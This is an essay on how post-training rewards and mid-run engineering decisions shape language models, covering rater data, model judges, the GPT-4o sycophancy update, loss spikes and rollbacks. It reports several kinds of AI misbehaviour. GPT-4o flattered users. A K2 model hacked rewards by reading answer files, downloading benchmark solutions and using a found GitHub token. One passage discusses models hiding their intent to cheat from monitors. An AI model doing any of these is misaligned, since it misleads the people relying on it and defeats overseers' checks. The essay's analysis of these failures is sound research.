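Reinforcement learning can exaggerate a narrow majority. Suppose a group of four rollouts has two direct answers that score 0.41 and two cautious ones that score 0. The mean and standard deviation are both about 0.2, so GRPO gives the answers advantages of +1 and −1. If 98% of the raters had preferred direct answers, the score difference would have been 3.9, but the advantages would have been the same, because dividing by the standard deviation discards the information about how strongly the raters agreed. The answers in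 a real group also differ in other ways, so a slight preference would usually have less influence than in this example.

Raters' choices also depend on their instructions. A developer might tell them to prefer the shorter of two correct answers, or to check every factual claim before choosing. New raters may read the same instruction differently from the people they replaced, so comparisons collected in September can reflect slightly different standards from those collected in March.

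Storing all the comparisons would preserve the reward model's training data, just as storing synthetic text removes the need to keep the model that wrote it. But a stored comparison normally records only which answer the rater chose, so a reviewer could not tell whether the rater had found an error in the other answer, liked the tone of the chosen one, or was in a hurry.

People still supply some of the training data for newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* lists information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate" among that model's data sources.

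### Written rules and model judges

A developer can give instructions to a language model instead of to raters and have it compare or score responses. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a document of general principles for their models, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls the Model Spec. For particular tasks, developers write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge can mark one at a time.

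The K2 Team used these methods alongside verifiers for the five experts that it later merged into its flagship. *K2-Horizon* describes how each expert got its scores:

| Expert | Work done by programs | Work done by a model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Search | | Checks whether the answer matches the reference |
| Tool use | Check the final state of the database | Marks a further set of checks |
| Office work | | Inspects the finished files against the task's criteria |
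| Reasoning | Score code, logic and multiple-choice questions | Scores mathematics and science |
| Instructions and abstention | Check rules on wording, length and format | Marks rubrics and factual answers |

All five used a model judge for at least part of the score. For rubrics, the judge decided on each criterion separately, and the score was the share of its decisions that matched the expected ones.

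The programs contain human choices too. When the team's software checks format rules, it accepts a response that passes either as written or after the software removes formatting marks or the first or last line. This lenient version avoids penalizing a model for a harmless introduction, but it can also credit a response that breaks the rule. The team used a strict version for its published benchmark results on following instructions.

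The scores for saying "I don't know" show how much can depend on one number. If a question had an answer in the data, a correct response earned 1, a wrong one 0, and declining to answer 0.25. If the question was one the model should decline, declining earned 1 and any attempt earned 0. Let $u$ be the chance that the question is one to decline, and $p$ the chance that the model would get it right if it isn't. An attempt earns $(1-u)p$ on average and declining earns $u + 0.25(1-u)$, so the model does better by attempting an answer when

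$$p > 0.25 + \frac{u}{1-u}$$

A model that knows a question is answerable should guess even if it is only 30% sure. If there is a 20% chance that the question is one to decline, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. Half of these questions were ones to decline, so a model that could not tell the two kinds apart would do best by never answering, because the threshold would be 125%. Changing 0.25 to 0.5 would make the model decline more often without making the program any longer.

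In the team's tests, this expert's score for avoiding invented answers rose from 15.1 to 20.8, while its accuracy on the same benchmark hardly changed, from 23.5 to 23.8.

The K2 Team also subtracted penalties for tool calls that were malformed, invented or repeated. During training, the office-work expert's score after penalties rose by 21.3 points, but its score for the work itself rose by only 11.0. About half the improvement therefore came from avoiding penalties rather than from better work.

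A judge model's own training also affects the model it scores. The K2 Team's judge for the reasoning expert was GPT-OSS-120B, which had already written many of the mathematical solutions in the pre-training text. If it made the same mistake in both roles, its scores would not correct what its solutions had taught, although a reliable reference answer makes this less likely. When the judge refused to score a rollout, the team excluded that rollout from the update. OpenAI's decisions about what GPT-OSS-120B should refuse could therefore affect which subjects a K2 model learns from.

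### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of combined scores is an update to GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The reinforcement learning for each update combines several reward signals. These cover such matters as whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. In the simplest arrangement, the score for an answer is a weighted sum:

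$$R = \sum_i w_i \, r_i$$

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had found this feedback useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations.

OpenAI has not published the weights, but made-up numbers show how adding a useful signal can lead training to reward flattery. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. The main reward signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the signal based on user feedback gives them 0.3 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.6 on the main signal and 0.4 on user feedback, the candid answer gets 0.60 and the flattering one 0.66, so training would favour flattery. In this example, the flattering answer scores higher whenever the weight on user feedback exceeds one third.

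OpenAI gives a similar explanation. In its early assessment, several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback probably made the problem worse because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. Memory seemed to increase sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports retraining the model without one of the changes, so the thumbs signal's contribution is unknown.

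Before release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests of ability and behaviour, and the results looked good. It also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the user tests relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. A model that had learned to collect approval would probably do well on them.

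None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release specifically measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI had not asked its expert testers, who talk with each new model, to look for it either. Some of them still said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable measurements and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

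The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said that it would:

- treat problems of behaviour such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a release, even when user tests look good;
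- add tests for sycophancy to its release process;
- give more weight to the impressions of expert testers;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release;
- announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, as saying that using thumbs-up data "at all" is risky. He doubted that anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

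As with the K2 Team's folder names, the training loop worked correctly. An inspector who read the scoring code could have seen that OpenAI had added a term for user feedback, but could not have learned from the code how often users reward flattery, or that the other changes would leave the main signal too weak to offset those rewards.

### A reward that favoured goblins

A year later, OpenAI described a stranger case that developed more slowly. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced how several of the company's models picked up a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common.

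At the time, ChatGPT users could choose among several personalities, including one called Nerdy. Its instructions asked for playful language but did not mention goblins. OpenAI found that Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs for the same task with and without these creature words. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score outputs with the words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

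OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins increased at nearly the same relative rate in responses with and without it. OpenAI suggests that fine-tuning then reinforced the habit, because some rewarded outputs containing the words became training examples and the next model used the words more readily. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further investigation found the same habit with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

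OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit in Codex, its programming tool.

This case is harmless, which makes it easier to study. Nobody had written a rule in favour of goblins, so a reviewer could have read the personality's instructions and the training loop without finding the preference. It showed up only when OpenAI compared the scores of many outputs, which it could do because it had noticed an unusual word that a computer can count. A reward that slightly favoured overconfident answers, for example, would be much harder to trace.

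### Whether verifiers remove the human part

A defender of the short program could reply that sycophancy and goblins are problems of a method that developers are leaving behind. Tülu 3 and DeepSeek's R1 made verifiers a larger part of post-training from 2024 onwards. A set of unit tests gives the same result for the same program every time. Fatigue and flattery don't affect the result, and a reviewer can read the tests.

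For tasks that programs can check, this change removes raters' disagreements from the score and lets a developer score millions of attempts. But people still have to decide which tasks to include and what counts as success. Before training its reasoning expert, the K2 Team removed questions with wrong reference answers and ambiguous questions with several correct answers. It also bought some tasks from outside suppliers. Surge AI's short training run used 1,700 tasks written by experts. In these cases, people write and check tasks before training starts instead of comparing answers.

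Verifiers also cover some subjects much better than others. *K2-Horizon* explains that a program can check research mathematics only after somebody has translated the argument into a formal language such as Lean. Even then, the program would not detect accompanying text that claimed more than the proof established. The K2 Team says that research-level problems with a reliable check are scarce in most public datasets. It is even harder to write a program that can tell whether a sympathetic answer to an unhappy user is flattery.

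A correct result can also come from the wrong behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which an agent earned a reward for reaching a coin in a game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Every successful attempt would have passed a check for whether the agent had collected it.

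### An audit of passing attempts

The K2 Team checked its released flagship model for reward hacking, in which a model passes a task's verifier by exploiting something in its environment instead of solving the task. The model had made eight attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, and 500 of the 712 attempts had passed the verifier. The team gave another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the full record of each passing attempt, along with the task, the reference solution and the verifier's output, and asked it whether the attempt was a real solution or reward hacking.

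The judge flagged 24 of the 500 passes, or 4.8%:

| What the model did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Read the expected answer in the files that set up the task | 8 |
| Copied the fix from the public software project on which the task was based | 5 |
| Used correct results that the supplied files happened to contain | 5 |
| Downloaded the benchmark's own solution and tests | 4 |
| Made the tests pass without doing the task | 2 |

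Counting these attempts as failures lowers the model's pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%. They came from only ten tasks, so fixing those would remove the problems found so far.

In one attempt, the model had to recover records from a database with an encrypted log file. When it opened the database, the database software deleted the log. The model then found a GitHub access token on the machine and used it to find the benchmark's public files, including another copy of the log. It decrypted that copy and recovered all 11 records. In its notes it wrote "Jackpot!" and observed that this approach would work with any version of the verifier. The same word appeared in three other passing attempts, and the judge flagged all of them.

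Whether this counts as cheating depends partly on the definition. The model performed the decryption the task was meant to test, but only after downloading a file it should not have had. The verifier checked the recovered records, which were correct, so it could not distinguish this attempt from an honest one.

The audit shows that a verifier can give full marks to a solution its designers would reject. It doesn't show that the model learned these tricks from the verifiers used in training, because it tested only the finished model, and the K2 Team had not used tasks related to Terminal-Bench in its reinforcement learning. The audit's judge is also a language model, and the team gives no error rate for it.

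Even a low rate of such passes could matter in training. Suppose a model attempts a task that is too hard for it in eight rollouts, and only one passes, because the model found the answer in a setup file. The scores have a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.33, so GRPO gives the successful rollout an advantage of 2.6. If the model had solved the task honestly in half the rollouts, each of those would have received an advantage of only 1. GRPO therefore reinforces a trick most strongly on tasks the model rarely solves without it.

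Penalising any rollout whose reasoning mentions finding the answer could make the problem harder to detect. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) points out that a model is easier to monitor if it states an intention to cheat in its reasoning. A model penalised for that statement could earn a higher score by omitting it and using the trick anyway. The K2 Team's programs for checking whether a response followed instructions looked only at the final response, not the reasoning.

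### What a reviewer could read

The different ways of producing a score leave a reviewer with different things to read:

| Source of the score | What a reviewer can read | What reading leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Their instructions, the screening test and their choices | Why each person chose an answer |
| User feedback | The ratings and the conversations, if users agreed to share them | Why users pressed a button, and who never did |
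| Reward model | The comparisons and the code that trained it | How it scores answers unlike those in the comparisons |
| Model judge | The constitution or rubric, and the prompt | How the judge applies them, and how its own training affects this |
| Verifier | The whole program, its tests and the reference answer | Whether some unintended solution would also pass |

A verifier is the only one of these that a reviewer could read completely, and some are short enough to check thoroughly. But Reflection kept nearly a million tasks for Beam, and at five minutes for each task and its verifier, one person would need about 40 working years to read them all. A reviewer could finish reading a constitution, which is far shorter, but would then have to test how consistently the judge followed it.

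OpenAI has agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can receive source code, training and evaluation data, checkpoints and technical documentation, depending on what each assessment needs. They can also talk to the researchers and engineers who did the work. One of the four, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Another, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment after post-training.

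## What engineers change while a run is under way

Engineers sometimes edit the code partway through a training run, or discard part of the run and try again. The final code may not show these changes, so an assessor who can talk to a developer's engineers could ask what they changed after training began.

The K2 Team treats automatic restarts as routine because hardware faults often stop large runs. *K2-Horizon* uses "intervention" only for a deliberate human change to a run's configuration, data or code. A restart resumes from the latest checkpoint and repeats at most 250 steps, while a rollback resumes from an earlier one. Most of the flagship's rollbacks followed a loss spike, a sudden jump in the training loss that may pass within a few steps or ruin the run.

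### How software watches the loss

Every 30 minutes, a monitor checked the flagship's losses for the previous 35 minutes. If ten consecutive steps had losses above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2, it relaunched the run from the last checkpoint saved before the trouble began. If the losses met only a looser test, with five consecutive steps above 0.95 and at least one above 0.99, it sent a notification without relaunching the run.

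In the first part of the run, the loss was normally about 0.9. At one step it jumped to 1.07, then fell straight back, and training continued unaffected. The monitor responds only to ten high losses in a row, so a jump like that doesn't trigger it.

The monitor is a short program, but people set its limits for one run and would have to change them if the normal loss shifted. The flagship's loss averaged 0.98 by the end of pre-training, so an ordinary stretch of training would often have met the monitor's first condition.

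Fixed limits are no use for comparing models whose losses differ. To count spikes across all its runs, the K2 Team measured how far each loss $y_t$ stood above the median $m_t$ of recent losses, relative to the usual fluctuation:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826 \, \mathrm{MAD}_t}$$

$\mathrm{MAD}_t$ is the median distance of recent losses from their own median, and the constant makes it comparable to a standard deviation. A spike episode begins when $z$ rises above 5 and ends when it stays below 2 for three steps. The jump to 1.07 had a $z$ of about 15, so the usual fluctuation at that point was about 0.012. Half the episodes in the first part of the flagship's run lasted four steps or fewer, and the largest reached a $z$ of about 950.

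### The flagship's forty rollbacks

A run with rollbacks has more than one branch. The accepted branch is the chain of segments that led to the released model, and the discarded branches are the segments the team abandoned. The flagship has two rows here because the team changed its training text partway through.

| Model, by weights | Steps | Episodes on the accepted branch | Episodes on discarded branches | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback, in steps |
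|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36 billion | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375 billion, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

Of the flagship's 40 rollbacks, 35 followed a spike episode. In phase 1, 69% of the episodes were on branches that the team discarded, compared with 35% in phase 2. These percentages make the discarded training look worse than it was, because a spike is counted again each time it recurs in a replay. The rollback count also includes both rollbacks triggered by the monitor and those chosen by engineers, since the team classified rollbacks only by how far the run went back.

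The deepest of the 40 rollbacks discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens, just under 1% of the flagship's pre-training text. The 7-billion-weight model's deepest rollback discarded 22,124 steps, or about 440 billion tokens, which is more than Gensyn's team used to train Open-1B.

In one phase 1 episode, the flagship's loss began to climb at step 84,114. It rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, stayed above 2 for 151 steps, and had not returned to normal when the branch ended at step 84,547. The run resumed from step 82,001, and nothing unusual happened over the same steps.

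The stretch near step 199,500 was much harder to pass. At about step 199,555 the loss jumped from 0.9 to 18, and the run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Across ten resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. The K2 Team then went back to step 196,000, and the replay from there passed the same point safely, as did four later resumes at step 199,500.

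But new spikes appeared near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times, and got past this stretch only after a rollback to step 200,000.

The K2 Team deliberately set no limit on how many times the monitor can retry the same checkpoint, because an engineer can infer from repeated failures that the checkpoint is bad. The engineer then decides how far to go back. Of the two rollbacks that worked here, one started 3,500 steps before the failing checkpoint and the other started 500 steps before it.

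Most attempts from the same checkpoint failed at the same place, so chance differences in rounding can't fully explain the failures. But the checkpoint didn't make failure certain, since one attempt in six got past that point.

### Whether the text is to blame

When the loss spiked during the training of PaLM, Google's large model of 2022, engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and skipped the batches of text around the spike. Skipping a batch could avoid a spike if that particular batch caused it. Meta's engineers kept a logbook while training OPT-175B and published it with the model, also in 2022. Their remedies included going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate.

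PaLM's developers also tried the skipped batches again from a different checkpoint, and the spikes did not return. The K2 models provide similar evidence that a batch can only set off a spike in a network that is already vulnerable to it. The models with 3.7 billion and 36 billion weights were trained on the same batches in the same order, with the same peak learning rate, but the smaller one had 225 spike episodes on its accepted branch and the larger one had 30.

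*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside such a network. In one spike, a model with 162 million weights read a harmless passage ending in "The Command" and had to predict "ery", to complete the word "Commandery". It put nearly all its probability on "ible" instead, and the loss for "ery" was 610. When the researchers replaced only "Command" with a comma, the loss fell to 12.7.

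They then tested skipping directly, using software that skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the recent average and restored an earlier state of the optimizer. The spikes came back a little later. Masking individual tokens with very high losses seemed to work better at first. Leaving out 0.2% of tokens removed the visible spikes, but the model then learned more slowly.

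The researchers deliberately produced the spikes in small models by using learning rates of 0.1 and above, whereas the K2 flagship's peak rate was 0.00014. Small models tolerate higher rates than large ones, but probably not a thousand times higher, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to spikes that arise naturally in large models. The results fit what happened near step 199,500, where going further back only moved the trouble to later steps.

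### Changes that have nothing to do with a spike

The biggest change during the flagship's pre-training was its move to phase 2. After 210,000 steps, the K2 Team switched to a mixture of training text with more web pages, less source code and more worked reasoning about code. More than half of the pre-training text came after this change.

The team kept the weights but discarded the optimizer's running averages. Without those averages, the first Adam update has an odd property. The corrected averages of the gradient $g$ and its square are simply $g$ and $g^2$, so each weight moves by

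$$\eta \, \frac{g}{\sqrt{g^2} + \epsilon} \approx \pm \eta$$

Until Adam has built new averages of the gradients, a weight with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a huge gradient. To limit the damage, the team restarted the learning rate at a ten-thousandth of its peak and raised it over 1,000 steps. With the team's settings, a gradient has almost no effect on Adam's averages after 100 steps, so Adam could build new ones while the updates were still small.

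The loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10 at the change, but most of that rise could be because the new text was harder to predict, so it doesn't show whether the model got worse.

The same institute had also changed the learning-rate schedule during its previous run. According to *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025), lowering the learning rate to zero had worked best in experiments on a model with 257 million weights. But in the main run, with 70 billion weights, progress stalled without any spike once the rate fell below 1% of its peak, so the engineers held it at 1% for the rest of pre-training.

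Marin, a project that develops language models in public, gives the most candid account of changes like these. Its engineers started their 32-billion-weight model with the recipe for an earlier 8-billion-weight model and planned to adapt the recipe as they went.

| Step | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 18,500 | Batch cut from 8,192 sequences to 7,680 | Only three of the four groups of chips were still available, and 8,192 doesn't divide by three |
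| 21,010 | Batch back to 8,192 | Move to another set of chips |
| 56,400 | Limit on the size of the gradient cut from 1.0 to 0.2 | Loss spikes |
| About 72,200 | New limit on unusually large updates | Loss spikes |
| About 74,000 to 80,000 | New limit switched off | Mistake |
| 80,000 | Different network design | Spikes that none of the limits prevented |
| 160,000 | Final stage, which the engineers ran twice | Faults in the first attempt's data |

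The limit on the gradient shrinks every entry in proportion when the gradient's overall length is too great. Marin had noticed that a long gradient often came before a spike. The K2 Team, however, found a signal in only the last ten steps before a spike, and it suspects that those steps may already be part of the spike. Marin's limits made the spikes milder but didn't stop them.

At step 80,000, Marin's engineers tried to stop spikes in the loss by rebuilding the optimizer's records, which helped for a few thousand steps. They then tried a different optimizer, which also failed. Finally, they added QK-Norm, which rescales the queries and keys before attention compares them. The loss rose at first, but it recovered within about 10 billion tokens and had no more spikes.

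The released model therefore had a different architecture for its first 2.7 trillion training tokens, about 42% of the total. Running the final code from the beginning would not reproduce Marin's training run.

The first of Marin's two attempts at the final stage scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Marin traced this to GSM8K test questions in the training text. They were in a different format from the one the test used, and the model did badly when it saw the unfamiliar format. Marin had already corrected the code to leave out the file with those questions, but its machines were still using a stored copy from before the correction. A reviewer who read only the corrected code would have concluded that the questions weren't in the training text.

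The first attempt also shuffled its text badly. To save memory, the software calculated the position of each item with a formula:

$$p(x) = (ax + b) \bmod N$$

For ten items, with $a = 3$ and $b = 0$, this gives the order 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7. With $a = 1$, the order doesn't change. If $a$ is small compared with the number of items, neighbouring documents stay close together, and the model may read a long run of similar text. Marin's engineers suspected this when the training loss shifted near step 190,000 while the loss on separate test text stayed the same.

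The engineers discarded the whole attempt, which had used more than a trillion tokens, and restarted the final stage with a better shuffle and different mathematics text. They also added educational Python code partway through. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1, and the score on a programming test rose from 29.3 to 42.7. Because they changed several things together, the contribution of each change is unknown.

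Marin's engineers had changed course even more often while training an earlier model. Marin divides that run into five phases and says the engineers planned none of them. When they got access to a larger set of chips, they tripled the batch size and raised the learning rate by a factor of about $\sqrt{3}$. They also noticed and corrected an outdated setting for how the network represents position. At 3.8 trillion tokens they began to wind the run down because they were running out of text. Then they found they had more time, so they raised the learning rate again and continued with a new collection of web pages.

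Some of these decisions had as much to do with schedules and chip supply as with machine learning. But every update depends on the batch size and the training text, so a chip shortage that leads engineers to change either one can also change the weights.

### Whether better methods are removing interventions

Other developers report much smoother runs. DeepSeek reported no rollbacks in pre-training DeepSeek-V3, and Kimi K2's developers reported no loss spikes. Five of the seven rows in the K2 Team's record also have 13 rollbacks or fewer. The team's 3.7-billion-weight model had one rollback in 1.1 million steps, and it went back only 453 steps. The flagship needed only three during mid-training, when the learning rate was mostly lower.

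These runs are good evidence for the short-program view. If a developer can start a program and leave it alone for trillions of tokens, then the method doesn't require engineers to rescue runs, and the rescues that do happen look more like the repairs any new machine needs.

Some of the permanent repairs are also very short. Adding QK-Norm, one extra operation in attention, ended Marin's spikes. Chen and colleagues trained five pairs of small models, and the models in each pair differed only in whether they had a learnable scale for their normalised values. All five models without a learnable scale had fast spikes, and all five with one trained smoothly.

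They also explain a slower kind of failure, which can ruin a run that looked healthy for most of its length. Before a network converts its scores $z_i$ for the possible next tokens into probabilities, it can add the same number $c$ to all of them without changing the result:

$$\frac{e^{z_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adam tends to make all the scores drift together in this way, which would be harmless in exact arithmetic. But suppose two tokens have scores of 1.2 and 1.6, which makes the second about 1.5 times as probable as the first. If both scores drift up by 300, they become 301.2 and 301.6. The 16-bit format that most large runs use rounds both to 302, so the tokens become equally probable.

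In tests on models with 28 million weights, runs with 16-bit arithmetic in the last layer eventually failed, while runs with 32-bit arithmetic there stayed stable. A small penalty on large scores also prevented the failure. Marin saw similar growth in the last layer during side experiments with its 8-billion-weight model and fixed it with the same penalty.

The trend towards smoother runs isn't steady, though, because developers keep changing other things. After its untroubled run with V3, DeepSeek trained a model with 1.6 trillion weights, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports "notable instability challenges". Rollbacks helped for a while, but the spikes returned. The K2 Team had milder problems. In *K2-V2*, where the learning rate fell throughout the run, nearly all the spikes came early. For most of its newer models, the team held the rate at its peak, and spikes continued late into training. The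 team suspects the constant rate is the reason.

DeepSeek eventually automated its procedure for recovering from loss spikes. The spikes seemed to come from a feedback loop between the network's experts and the router, which sends each token to some of the experts. After detecting a spike, DeepSeek's software rewinds training a short way and switches to a mode that computes most of the network with the current weights $\theta_t$ but chooses the experts with slightly older ones, $\theta_{t-\Delta t}$. This slows training by about 20%, so the software returns to the normal mode after a while. DeepSeek also limited the size of some values inside the experts. It says both measures work but nobody fully understands why.

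*COPUS* (Sakip, Fuadi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automatically changes the batch size during a run, along with how the run divides its work among GPUs. The software estimates how much the model would learn from each sequence at a given batch size and multiplies that by the number of sequences the machines can process per second. On models with 3 to 32 billion weights, it reached the same loss 3.9% to 8.0% sooner on average than the fastest alternative.

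A rule in the code can be inspected in a way that an engineer's judgement can't, which a defender of the short program can welcome. But the rule's effect still depends on events during the run. DeepSeek's software changes the calculation only after a spike, and nobody knows beforehand when one will come. With the software Sakip and colleagues describe, identical code could produce different batch sizes, and therefore different weights, on faster or slower chips.

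Engineers can also miss problems if they monitor only the loss. During mid-training of the K2 Team's 3.7-billion-weight model, scores on two benchmarks suddenly fell by about 28 and 15 points, while the loss showed nothing unusual. Both scores had recovered by the next test, but a developer who happened to stop at the checkpoint with the low scores would have released a much weaker model.

### What a log would let an outsider repeat

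The flagship's rollbacks take only a few hundred bytes to record, which suggests that a complete log could be short. Such a log would let an outsider repeat the large changes. For example, another team could start from Marin's checkpoint at step 80,000, add QK-Norm, raise the learning rate over 1,000 steps as Marin did, and see whether the spikes disappear. It could also continue from the same checkpoint with the old design for comparison. Similarly, a team could start from the K2 flagship's weights at the end of phase 1 and continue training on a different mixture of text.

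The rescues would be harder to repeat. The K2 Team deleted most of its checkpoints as the run went on, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps. An outsider studying the failures after step 199,500 would probably have to start from step 195,000. The team's replay from step 196,000 passed the first failure without a spike, so the outsider might never see that failure.

A log that followed the K2 Team's definition would also miss unintended faults, because it would record only deliberate changes. Marin, for example, accidentally switched off its limit on large updates, and its machines used the old copy of the GSM8K questions by mistake. To catch such faults, a developer would need to record what the machines ran and read at every step, as well as what the engineers meant them to do.

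Even a perfect record of a run covers only the path the engineers took. The flagship's discarded branches ended soon after their spikes, so nobody can compare the released model with one left to recover on its own. Several people advised Marin that a spike is harmless if the loss quickly returns to its old course. That may be true of the average loss, but the average is a poor guide to how the model behaves on rare inputs.

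The log's usefulness also depends on how exactly the software reproduces its arithmetic. If it is as exact as Open-1B's, an outsider could follow the accepted branch from one recorded change to the next and finish with the same weights. With ordinary software, the new run would drift from the original and have spikes at different steps, so the outsider's engineers would have to decide for themselves how far to go back.

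## How much of the pipeline could be removed

Engineers have to retrain a model with parts of the pipeline left out to learn which parts it needed. Repeating the full run only checks that its log is complete. If most of the machinery has merely accumulated over the years, a much smaller pipeline should produce a model about as good. A much worse model would favor the view that the whole pipeline is the program.

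### Leaving out one part at a time

Suppose a pipeline $P$ uses an amount of computation $C$ and a body of data $D$, and the resulting model gets a score $Q$ on some test. The effect of part $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = Q(P; C, D) - Q(P \setminus i; C, D)$$

where $P \setminus i$ is the pipeline without that part. An effect near zero means that the model didn't need the part to reach that score.

How much of the pipeline could be removed depends on whether the amount of training text or the training time is fixed. AMD's rearranged communication changed the average score by only 0.05 points when models with and without it were trained on the same amount of text, so a developer could apparently drop it. In a fixed number of hours, though, the model without it would have been trained on 11% less text.

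Parts can also be redundant with each other. Suppose either of two filters would catch a batch of faulty documents, and the model scores 60 with at least one filter and 50 with neither. Removing either filter alone doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it by 10 points.

Some parts of a pipeline make training worse. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which AI agents looked for ways to train a small GPT-2-style network in fewer steps, changing only the optimizer, the schedules, the initial weights and some settings. The agents got the number of steps down to 2,930, from a best human result of 2,990. One gain of about 20 steps came from removing pieces of an optimizer one by one, because some of them were slowing training down.

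The agents could do such tests because their roughly 10,000 runs averaged only about 1.4 GPU-hours each. Testing the removal of one part of the K2 flagship's pre-training would mean repeating about $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, so nearly all the evidence comes from small models.

### Small pipelines against GPT-2

Karpathy's nanochat is an attempt to match the largest GPT-2 model, which OpenAI trained in 2019 for about 43,000 dollars. The two are compared on CORE, a combination of 22 benchmarks on which GPT-2 scores 0.2565. The first version of nanochat, which Willison described in October 2025, took about 12 hours on a machine with eight H100 GPUs to do slightly better than GPT-2. By the time of Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026), about 1,000 lines of code could do this in three hours for 73 dollars.

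| Date in 2026 | Hours | CORE | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | 0.2585 | First entry |
| 2 February | 2.91 | 0.2578 | Some arithmetic in 8 bits |
| 5 February | 2.76 | 0.2602 | A million tokens per step |
| 4 March | 2.02 | 0.2571 | Different training text |
| 14 March | 1.65 | 0.2626 | Changes from automated research |

The first four rows come from Karpathy's README. The time in the last row comes from RepoPilot, and the score comes from Apidog's *train your own chatgpt*. At 24 dollars an hour, the run in that row would cost about 40 dollars.

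The biggest cut in training time in the table, 27%, came from switching the training text to ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia. Nvidia had made ClimbMix by sorting web text into clusters and training small models to search for a good mixture of them. Nanochat's own code stayed short, but its pipeline now included the results of that search.

Part of the fall in cost since 2019 came from cheaper computation rather than better methods. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that a dollar bought roughly ten times as much computation in 2024 as in 2019.

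GPT-2 is also a low bar. In his README, Karpathy puts one of these runs at about $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations and says that talking to the resulting model is like talking to a kindergartener. The largest K2 model took about 50,000 times as much computation in pre-training alone. Nanochat shows that a small pipeline can match a frontier model from 2019, but it remains unclear whether one could produce a model that repairs software or searches the web for an hour.

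### What the speed-run records removed and added

In the nanoGPT speed run, contributors compete to be the fastest to train a network with 124 million weights to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, using eight H100s. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, during which the time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. In June, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) claimed a time of 77.5 seconds, 2.2 seconds faster than the previous best.

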